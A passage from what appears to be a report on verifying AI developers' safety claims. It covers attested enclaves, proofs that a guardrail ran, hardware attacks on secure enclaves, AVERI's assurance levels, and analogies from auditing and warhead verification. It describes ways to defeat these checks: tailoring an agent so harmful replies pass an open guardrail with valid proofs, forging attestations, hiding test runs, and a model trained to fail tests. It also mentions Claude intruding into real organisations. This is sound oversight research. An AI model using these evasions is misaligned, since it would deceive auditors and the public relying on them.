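The log might also help with completeness. The enclave publishes one report when it starts and another when it finishes, so if both went into a log that the developer couldn't edit, an outsider could notice an audit that began but never produced a result. A developer could still rehearse on its own questions. Customers would also have to trust the quality of the test, because the auditor shares its questions only with a regulator.

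Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time required running the model on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests.

| Measure | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
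| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the AI chip with an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the speeds in the table, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about nine minutes in the enclave and five seconds on the AI chip. Most of that delay came from using an ordinary processor, since adding the enclave reduced its speed by only about a tenth. The prototype's costs are therefore a poor guide to what an enclave on an H100 would cost now.

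Compression causes a more lasting problem. The design lets a developer audit the compressed model and sell the original, on the argument that one is a fair approximation of the other. The two performed almost identically on the toxicity test, giving 12 and 13 toxic replies out of 500. On the knowledge test the original scored 7.5 percentage points higher, although much of the gap came from replies that the marking program couldn't read. Excluding those replies, the compressed model scored 57.4 per cent. If this had been a test of dangerous knowledge with a limit of 55 per cent, the compressed model would have passed on its raw score and the original would have failed, so a customer using the original would need an audit of that model.

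Like AVERI, a customer has to trust the company behind the enclave, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on several companies' hardware. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken. Someone trying to forge the result would need to break all three, and the chance of that is one in 8,000. But a thief would need only one broken enclave to steal the weights or the questions, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 14 per cent. The developer's security team may therefore object to using several kinds of enclave, even though it makes the audit more convincing.

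### Proof that a filter ran

An audit of the weights, like a FlashProve proof, does not cover the filters around the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an enclave to show that a particular filter ran. The paper calls this filter a *guardrail*, meaning a program that screens what an AI system receives, does or produces. The system is for AI agents that strangers meet online, such as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The developer of such an agent may advertise a guardrail and never switch it on.

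The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in an enclave. The developer loads the private agent only after the chip has measured the wrapper, so the agent's instructions stay secret. All messages to and from the agent pass through the wrapper. When a user asks for proof, the chip signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user compares the measurement with the published code and confirms that the hash matches the conversation.

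Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system in three ways. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The user's check detected every change. This was expected, because any such change produces a different hash or invalidates the signature, so the trials mainly confirm that the software has no obvious mistakes. They didn't test whether a developer could leave the guardrail intact and find a way to fool it.

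The enclave slowed the agent by 34 per cent on average. Signing a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The developer also had to rent a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $140 a month, which a business could easily afford.

The guardrail's own mistakes are a greater limitation. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a public model, to screen for harmful content and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations. Its *recall* on unsafe content was 0.54, meaning that it flagged about 54 of every 100 unsafe items. The developer could still present a valid proof that the guardrail had run on each of the 100, including the 46 or so that it missed.

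A user reading a reply that passed the guardrail might prefer to know how often such replies are unsafe. In this test, about 13 of every 100 items that Llama Guard labelled safe were unsafe. That figure depends on the mix of conversations and would be higher for an agent that received a larger share of dangerous requests. About 41 of every 100 items that Llama Guard flagged were harmless.

A dishonest developer could make the misses far more common. The guardrail has to be open-source so that users can recognise its measurement, so the developer can also study it and write an agent whose harmful replies get through. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news bot that misleads its readers while presenting valid proofs. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. They also say that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and suggest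 that developers load only written instructions after the measurement is taken.

In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent it text through OpenRouter, an online service that offers many companies' models. The signed report could therefore show that the wrapper had requested a verdict, but not which model had produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

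Despite these limits, such a proof could have exposed Anthropic's missing filters. An inspector who asked for a proof on a conversation from the human-feedback platforms would have received either nothing or a report with the wrong measurement. Anthropic could have kept the filters' code private by letting an auditor read it in confidence and publish the expected measurement.

### Inputs that the measurement missed

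An attestation report is a claim that can rest on hidden inputs. Meta built an enclave system to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in that system, eight of them severe.

Several of the problems were gaps in what the attestation report covered. The system loaded some settings after taking its measurements, so a malicious insider at Meta could have changed what ran in the enclave without invalidating the report. The WhatsApp app also accepted the version number reported by the chip's firmware instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so outdated firmware with known weaknesses could have passed as current. Because the reports contained no fresh random number, an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused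 its report indefinitely.

Meta fixed all the severe problems before launch. It resolved 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones alone. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can work for this purpose, but that other teams are likely to repeat the same subtle mistakes. An attacker would have to exploit these weaknesses deliberately, but the engineers introduced them by accident while trying to make the system secure. A customer who made all three standard checks would have missed the unmeasured settings, because finding them required examining the whole design.

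Meta, one of the world's largest software companies, also had difficulty making its commercial product fully reproducible. This suggests that a little extra care would not be enough to fix the same weakness in the Gemini test.

### Physical access to the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, an attack on secure enclaves. It works on some Intel and AMD processors and requires physical access to the computer. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could obtain the secret keys used to sign attestation reports, then run AI software without protection while appearing to use Nvidia's enclave technology. An evaluator who received a report forged with these keys would see a valid signature and the expected measurements, even though the developer could be running any program.

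All three manufacturers acknowledged the finding, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix, because its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel kept to its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also required physical access, for which the company released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

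The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and can rely on the data centre's locks and guards. It is much less reassuring in a safety audit, because the developer may own the data centre. The people who can open the machine would then work for the company whose claim the evaluator is checking. Google was in this situation during the Gemini test.

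Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw that could let a malicious cloud company read an enclave's memory and forge reports on AMD chips. The Gemini test used an Intel processor, but researchers, some of them at Google, have studied what a malicious host could infer from activity inside Intel's TDX. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent such inferences. This attack threatens the secrecy of prompts and weights more than the truth of a test result.

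Developers and evaluators can reduce the risk from physical access by using a data centre that neither of them owns, as in the 2024 trial, but the developer would then have to trust another company with its weights. Another precaution is to accept reports only from chips on a published list. Meta restricted which processors its system would trust and recorded approved machines in outside logs. Such a list would stop an attacker from using a key taken from a chip bought elsewhere, but it offers little protection if the attacker owns an approved machine.

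*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a more ambitious proposal from April 2025, would change the hardware by putting each AI chip in a sealed case that would erase the chip's secret keys if anyone tried to open it. Anyone could inspect the design, and the cases would have to withstand tampering even by governments. According to the paper, early versions might have to compromise on security.

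## How the cases compare, and what ties hidden inputs to outside evidence

The table compares the cases from the viewpoint of the outsider with the best access. "Proved" means this outsider could settle the question with a mathematical proof, a chip's signature or its own work. "Sampled" means it saw some of the evidence, "stated" means it relied on the company's word, and "not addressed" means the check did not cover the question.

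| Case | Execution | Identity | Accuracy | Completeness | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Proved | Stated | Sampled | Stated | Sampled |
| Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, with METR's reviews | Sampled | Stated | Sampled | Stated | Sampled |
| Anthropic's filters and test records, before it corrected them | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| New York bias audits | Proved | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not addressed |
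| Compliance statements under SB 53 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not addressed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of scores and training | Proved | Sampled | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Enclave test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Proved | Stated | Proved | Not addressed | Not addressed |

No outsider proved completeness in any of the seven cases, or even checked it by sampling. Execution was much better verified, probably because a computation has definite steps that another person can repeat or a program can prove.

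The most rigorous checks address the fewest questions. A zero-knowledge proof establishes little beyond the fact that a specified computation was run, while METR's reviewers addressed most of the questions but had weaker evidence on each. A developer that offers both a proof and a reviewer's report is therefore providing two different kinds of assurance.

Some entries marked "proved" are limited. In New York, "proved" applies only to the auditor's arithmetic, and in the Gemini test it depends on Google's code, part of which AVERI could not read. The Gemini test is still the only case where an outsider directly established accuracy, because AVERI supplied the questions and marked the answers itself. The proofs differ from the other cases on identity because customers can challenge individual replies.

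### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor needs a way to tell readers how much it checked. AVERI proposed one in a paper released with its launch in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which apply to audits of a whole company, not just one model. The cost figures are AVERI's rough estimates.

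| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Models through an online connection, with filters on or off; written representations | Unredacted safety arguments; samples of test and training logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Weights, training data, and any system or decision | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
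| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed models | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Completely new methods of evasion |
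| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready | Already, in January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements as true, while an AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents to decide where to look but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers directly. The AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and compares the model it is auditing with the one customers use.

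AVERI's scheme does not seriously address deception until AAL-3. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the sampled areas are typical of the rest. Even AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so it would not satisfy a very suspicious reader in a high-stakes case.

The developer that ran its test of 100 dangerous tasks twice scored 31 and then 12, and reported only the 12. An AAL-1 auditor would ask whether there had been other runs and record the answer. An AAL-2 auditor would see a sample of the testing logs, which might include the earlier run. An AAL-3 auditor would have a full account of the company's computing and could ask what each block of it was for, but a single test uses so little computing that the auditor could still miss it. If the developer had tried to hide the run,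 the AAL-2 auditor would probably miss it, because the developer could remove the run from the logs before the auditor drew a sample.

The levels also guard against a mistake that AVERI calls "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible system, finds it sound, and treats it as typical. An auditor examining Anthropic's customer service in 2025 could have found the biological filters working and missed the feedback platforms, where the filters were off.

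### Where the cases fall, and how the dates have held up

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1. METR tested the model directly but relied on OpenAI's questionnaire answers for much of what it knew about training and monitoring. METR's eleven weeks of work on the pace of Anthropic's research, which used about 15 interviews and internal data on computing, came much closer to AAL-2. But the work covered only one question, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

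The Gemini test is harder to assign to a single level. Remote attestation belongs to AAL-4, but AVERI learned almost nothing about how Google trains, monitors or governs its models, so the test would barely reach AAL-1 as an audit of a company. A developer could easily advertise the hardware and let customers assume that the company's training, monitoring and governance had been checked too.

AVERI's date for AAL-2 was optimistic. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still found that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It recommended that developers immediately start hosting evaluators with employee-like access, and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October, so one company had something like AAL-2 a few months after AVERI's date.

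The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) stated more harshly that safety claims still rested entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had chosen. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, since anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and METR has tested three such models. But the claim is close to true for models with secret weights.

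Reaching AAL-3 in early 2027 now looks very unlikely. AVERI said that date depended on large investments starting soon, and it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company would pay the auditor. The White House accord's deadlines don't guarantee that authority or that funding arrangement.

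### What accountants do with the company's own figures

Financial auditors also work largely from documents produced by the company they audit, so the PCAOB's evidence standard requires them to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls for ensuring that it is. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

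Accuracy and completeness require tests that run in opposite directions. Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of the year's sales. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the list and looks for the delivery note behind each one. This can't reveal a sale missing from the list. To test completeness, the auditor picks delivery notes from the warehouse and checks that the matching sale is on the list.

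An AI auditor could do the same with a developer's list of test runs. Picking runs from the list and reading their logs would test its accuracy. To test completeness, the auditor would have to start from another source, such as the cloud provider's bills, and check that each block of computing billed appears on the list. Most of the checks in the table failed on completeness because the outsider started from the developer's list and had no independent source to compare it with.

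An auditor of an AI company could test the company's controls instead of reading millions of transcripts. This works only if the controls are good, and Anthropic's logging failed along with its biological filters.

Under the same PCAOB standard, asking a company's staff questions does not by itself provide enough evidence, so an auditor in METR's position could not have accepted Anthropic's checklist answers without further work. The PCAOB also warns that collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. More answers from the person who misunderstood the training records, for example, would not have corrected the mistake.

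Accountants do not always follow their own rule. Insufficient testing of data, or of the controls over it, accounted for 17 per cent of the deficiencies found in the PCAOB's 2021 and 2022 inspections. AI auditors will probably do worse at first, because their profession is younger and they have fewer legal powers.

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and reports that it found nothing to suggest the company's statement is wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to give an opinion that the statement is fair. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

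AVERI's sample conclusions follow a similar pattern. Its AAL-1 auditor looked for three weeks and "found no evidence" that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, while its AAL-2 auditor "confirmed" that the company had followed its release rule. A reader who takes "found no evidence" as confirmation may wrongly believe that the auditor ruled the danger out.

AAL-4 has no clear equivalent in accounting. AVERI took the idea of very high assurance from arms control, where each side must assume the other will cheat if it can.

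### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Past nuclear treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. A future treaty might limit warheads, including those in storage. An inspector would have to confirm that an object due for destruction was a real warhead, but the country that owns it, called the *host*, cannot let the inspector learn the warhead's design.

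One solution is an *information barrier*, a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. But both sides have to trust the machine. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) points out that the host would usually supply it, and could have hidden a switch that turns the light green. AVERI had a milder version of this problem when it ran its test on Google's hardware.

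In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a protocol that lets an inspector compare each object with a reference warhead without ever measuring the secret. The comparison uses a beam of neutrons and a bank of detectors that count the neutrons passing through.

Suppose both sides agree that each detector should finish on 1,000 counts, the number it would record with nothing in the beam. At one position, the reference warhead lets through 300. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, and loads every other detector with whatever number would bring its total to 1,000. When the inspector puts a matching warhead in the beam, every detector finishes on about 1,000. The inspector sees a blank picture and learns nothing about the design.

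A fake that let through 450 neutrons at that position would bring the total to 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so the difference would stand out. The host might try to avoid this by loading the detector with 550, so that the fake's total came to 1,000. To prevent that, the inspector decides which set of detectors goes with which object only after the host has prepared them all. With one reference and one fake, a host that had prepared a set for each would escape detection half the time. Its chance of escaping detection in five rounds running would be about 3 per cent.

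More objects make cheating harder still. Philippe and colleagues calculate that a host hiding one fake among 25 inspected objects would have a 96 per cent chance of being caught in a single round. Real measurements can miss a mismatch, so Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for a test that does so 10 per cent of the time. With ten objects, the host's best chance of escaping detection in one round would then be 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. They tried the method on blocks of steel and aluminium and could tell altered patterns from the original.

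The value of a match also depends on what the measurement can distinguish. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) note that the original neutron method could not, on its own, distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Their method uses a beam that produces a different signal for each isotope, and it distinguished uranium from a sheet of lead chosen to resemble it. The original method's limitation was again a problem of adequacy, which better cryptography would not have solved.

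### Who chooses the reference

None of these calculations help if the reference is a fake, because every object could then match it perfectly. A panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made this its central objection. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the items a host declared could be identical and still be equivalent to "an empty container".

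The protocol's inventors never claimed that it could authenticate the reference warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2012 paper on an earlier version, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, assumed that someone had already confirmed the reference as genuine. A zero-knowledge proof about training data has the same gap, since the committed dataset may be false.

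The proposed remedy is for the inspector to choose the reference warhead from missiles on active duty. Vavrek and colleagues describe an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site, where the inspector picks a warhead at random. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a partial precedent. According to the National Academies, it allowed a few inspections each year to confirm the number of weapons on a selected missile.

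This works because the host relies on its missiles to deter an attack, so it has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads. If it put fakes on 5 per cent of its missiles, a randomly chosen missile would carry a fake only 5 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of supplying a false reference, it would have to disarm half its force. The inspector still doesn't know what is inside the chosen warhead, but to deceive the inspector the host would have to weaken its deterrent, which it values much more than the deception.

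The remedy is incomplete because the inspector must still be sure that nobody swaps the reference on its way from the missile to the test. A second paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol* by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, adds that the reference has to be present at every later inspection, so someone must guard it in between, perhaps for years. Vavrek and colleagues regard a full solution as an open question, because it would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

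The closest AI equivalent of a missile on active duty is the model serving paying customers. An auditor could pick replies at random and ask for proof that they came from the weights that passed the safety test, as a customer could with a zero-knowledge proof. A developer that had weakened a model specially for the test would then have to sell that weakened model and lose customers to its rivals.

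The comparison does not hold for models that a company uses only internally. A developer might sell a cautious model while its own staff used a stronger one for research, and randomly sampling customers' replies would not reveal this. The comparison also works better for ability than for safety, because customers would soon notice if a model became worse at programming, but most would never find out that it had become better at refusing to help with biological weapons.

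### Five outside anchors for AI

*Random selection by the auditor* is the easiest part of the warhead protocol to borrow. Marleau and colleagues, who were sceptical about much of the protocol, considered the inspector's late choice one of its most important features. An AI developer could commit to a complete list of its tests before the auditor chooses which ones to repeat. If the developer had run 500 tests of similar size, repeating ten would need about 2 per cent of the original computing, plus staff time to set them up.

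Auditors must select items at random if they want to draw conclusions about the items they don't check. The PCAOB's standard lets them pick items that look suspicious, but they may not project those results to the rest. Random selection fails when the list of items is incomplete, and it is poor at finding rare events, such as Claude's intrusions into real organisations.

*Separate interviews* mainly take up staff time, which a developer would rather use for other work. They are most useful for finding out where to look. An engineer might mention in passing a group of machines that appears in none of the company's documents, and the auditor could then ask for its records. Interviews are weaker as evidence on their own, because staff may share a mistaken belief or rehearse an account.

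An *independent sensor* lets the auditor measure something without asking the developer for the figure. In the warhead protocol, both sides monitor the neutron beam with their own instruments, so neither has to trust the other about how long the beam was on. The network tap proposed for training runs would do a similar job, and so could an electricity meter on a data centre. A meter is cheap, but a network tap would take serious engineering, and the developer's security staff would reasonably see it as a possible spying device.

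Philippe and colleagues suggest a way to address that fear. The inspector supplies a device that can output only a pass or a fail. The host runs the inspection, commits to the results without revealing them, then keeps the device and can take it apart. The host releases the results once it is satisfied that the device worked as claimed. An AI auditor could do the same with simple equipment, but few auditors could afford to give away an expensive machine after every visit.

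Sensors also fail in more ordinary ways. A sensor installed at the wrong building records nothing useful, and a developer with sole access to the device before the test may tamper with it. An electricity meter could show that a data centre was busy for a week, but not whether its machines were training a model or answering customers' queries.

*Data signed at source* deals with outside evidence that passes through the developer's hands. A cloud provider's bill is independent evidence when the provider sends it straight to the auditor, but much less so when the developer forwards a copy. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a new rule requires financial auditors to evaluate the reliability of external electronic information that reaches them through the company they audit (PCAOB, 2025). They must find out how the company received and handled the information, and test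 either whether the company changed it or the controls that should have prevented changes.

A digital signature makes changes very easy to detect, because altering one figure in a signed bill invalidates the signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes producing signed records inside the hardware. A small processor would sit between each AI chip and everything else, monitor all the data going in and out, and sign statements about that data. Many such processors could combine their records to show that a training run stayed below a computing limit without revealing exactly how much computing it used.

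This would be expensive, because someone would have to build the hardware and guard its supply chain well enough to satisfy every party. The proposal also allows for mandatory updates, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. Developers would not want this requirement during a long training run.

Like an enclave's report, a signed record can contain false data or come from someone who stole the key. The developer can also withhold a signed record that it dislikes. Numbering the records consecutively would help auditors notice this. An auditor who received records 1 to 40 without number 17 would know to ask for it.

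*Reporting channels for staff* can bring out facts that nobody wrote down. A channel costs little to run, but someone has to investigate reports that turn out to be mistaken or malicious, and employees who report may lose their careers. At AAL-4, AVERI would offer bounties to people who reveal computing that the company has not accounted for. A bounty might persuade a frightened engineer to speak, but it would also attract people hoping for money, so the auditor should pay only after confirming the report.

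These channels are strongest against deliberate falsification, where most other anchors are weak. A group of managers can prepare a false set of records, but they usually need several other people to keep quiet about it. The channels don't help with a mistake that nobody has noticed, and people without legal protection, such as the contractors left out of SB 53's new rules, may not dare to use them.

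The anchors give stronger evidence together, provided they don't depend on the same people. To hide the run that scored 31, a developer that rents its computers would have to remove the run from its list, get the cloud provider to change a signed bill, and rely on the engineers to say nothing. A developer that owns its data centre receives no such bill, so its auditor would have to install a meter on the building or a device on the network before the test.

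## How far a partial check should raise confidence

Even with good outside anchors, someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know how much more to trust it after it passes a partial check. That depends mainly on how often an unsafe system would also pass. They can calculate it with *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### Odds before and after a pass

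The rule is simplest with odds. If four in five systems of some kind are safe, the odds that any one of them is safe are 4 to 1, which is the same as 80 per cent confidence. After the system passes a check:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

The *strength* of the evidence from a passed check is P(pass | safe), the probability that a safe system passes, divided by P(pass | unsafe), the probability that an unsafe one does. If safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, the strength is 1, and a pass should not change the reader's confidence that the system is safe.

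The figures in this example are invented. The odds that the system is safe start at 4 to 1, and a safe system always passes. An unsafe system can pass in three ways: the developer fakes the execution of the test (probability 0.10), someone supplies false inputs (0.20), or the test is too weak to reveal the danger (0.10). If each unsafe system that passes does so in only one of these ways, the probabilities add up to 0.40. A safe system is then 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5, times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the odds to 10 to 1 and confidence to 90.9 per cent.

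Counting systems gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 systems, all 800 safe ones pass, and so do 80 of the 200 unsafe ones. So 800 of the 880 systems that pass are safe.

| Routes closed | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Odds after a pass | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| Faked execution | 0.30 | 13.3 to 1 | 93.0% |
| False inputs | 0.20 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
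| Both | 0.10 | 40 to 1 | 97.6% |

Proving execution by itself adds only about two percentage points of confidence and raises the odds that the system is safe by a third, because most of the unsafe systems that pass use another route. Once the inputs are secure, the same proof doubles the odds, from 20:1 to 40:1.

Real routes can overlap, in which case closing one raises confidence less. For example, a developer might fake the execution of a test that was too weak anyway. Realistic probabilities are also hard to find. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025) reports that putting numbers on an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks was challenging, although making the estimates could improve the argument. The percentages in the table are therefore more useful for comparing checks than for judging any particular system.

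### The limit set by an open route

In this example, no proof of execution or of the inputs can raise the odds above 40 to 1, because the weak test still passes one unsafe system in ten. More generally, let *u* be the probability that an unsafe system passes by a route the checks leave open. P(pass | unsafe) is at least *u* and P(pass | safe) is at most 1, so the strength of the evidence, P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe), cannot exceed 1 ÷ *u*.

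When *u* is 0.10, the limit on strength is 10. To reach 99 per cent confidence from the same starting odds, a reader would need a strength of about 25, so the open routes together would have to let through no more than 4 per cent of unsafe systems. Repeating a proof doesn't help, because the systems that got through the weak test once will get through it again.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a similar limit, called the "evidential ceiling", for tests that find nothing wrong. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one does so half as often. If a model answers 520 prompts without a harmful answer, that result has a strength of only 1.3 and would raise confidence from 80 to about 84 per cent. If both rates were ten times as high, the same result would have a strength of about 14 and raise confidence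 to 98 per cent. Rescoring or combining the answers afterwards cannot raise the ceiling.

Better testers can raise the strength of the evidence. Kaur imagines a team that gets harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If that team tries once and fails, the strength is 9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about the rarer harm. Calculating the team's strength also requires its success rate against acceptable models, because a team that succeeded equally often against both kinds would provide no evidence.

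### When a cheating developer changes route

The table assumes that closing one route leaves the others as they were, but a developer that intends to cheat may switch to another. Suppose every developer that would have faked the execution now edits the records before giving them to the proved program. The chance of passing by using false inputs rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the total returns to 0.40. Confidence after a pass is then 90.9 per cent again, so the proof is still valid but no longer raises confidence. If only half of those developers switch, the total is 0.35 and confidence is about 92 per cent.

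A developer that can no longer fake the inputs can fake the execution instead, and if that is easy, the gain from securing the inputs can disappear. Securing both is better, though a determined developer could still train its model to fail the test. More of the gain survives when the remaining ways to cheat are harder. For example, editing records may require help from several employees, while running the wrong program may take only one.

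Honest mistakes don't shift in this way. An engineer who would have loaded the wrong test program by mistake doesn't start corrupting records because an automatic check caught the error. If all the execution failures in the example were mistakes, the proof would raise confidence by the full amount, to 93.0 per cent. If mistakes accounted for 0.06 of the 0.10 and the rest were due to cheats who all switched methods, confidence would be about 92.2 per cent. A reader who mainly fears carelessness should therefore value the proof more than one who mainly fears fraud.

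### When cheating stops paying

Whether a developer switches depends partly on whether the other route pays. For a developer that cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The penalty includes everything the developer would lose if caught, such as customers, contracts and statutory fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for companies that handle personal data, and also calculates the chance that an auditor finds a fault. If the auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 per cent of the faults in them, the chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Over three yearly audits, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.68³, or 0.686.

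Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by falsifying its inputs and lose $50 million if caught. With one audit, the expected penalty is $16 million, which is less than the gain. Three audits raise it to about $34 million, making cheating unprofitable, provided the evidence survives and the developer cares about being caught in the third year. A proof of execution would mostly lead cheats to falsify their inputs if there were only one audit. With three, the proof would keep its value, and developers would also have less reason to falsify inputs.

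Raising the penalty to $100 million would make a single audit sufficient, but only if the auditor kept checking as often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in models where the inspector also chooses how often to check. A larger penalty makes cheating less attractive, so the inspector saves money by checking less, until cheating is just worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the rate of good behaviour depends on the inspector's costs and rewards. Customers might therefore gain more from a law that funds inspections than from one that only raises fines.

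### How to read a blacked-out paragraph

A developer can also avoid a check by withholding the evidence. Suppose it publishes its score of 12 out of 100 dangerous tasks but blacks out a paragraph headed "Second test". Economists have studied what a reader should conclude when information is withheld in this way.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. A seller who says nothing should expect the buyer to assume the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does better by disclosing the number. Grossman assumed that sellers know what is in the box and do not lie, and that buyers can check any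 statement afterwards at no cost.

By the same reasoning, if nothing else could explain the redaction, a reader who knows that the developer finished the second test should assume the worst about the redacted score. A developer that scored 12 again would have published the figure, and one that scored 19 would have published it to avoid suspicion of something higher.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal them but not misreport them. The buyer treats anything withheld as unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom pointed out that this works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The reader can tell from the heading "Second test" that something is missing. If the developer deleted the heading too, the reader would have no sign that anything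 had been withheld.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a short safety summary could do the same. If a developer ran 27 tests and had room to report only five, the reader should assume the other 22 went no better than the worst of those five.

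The argument becomes much weaker when the audience can't tell whether the sender has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one who has no news.

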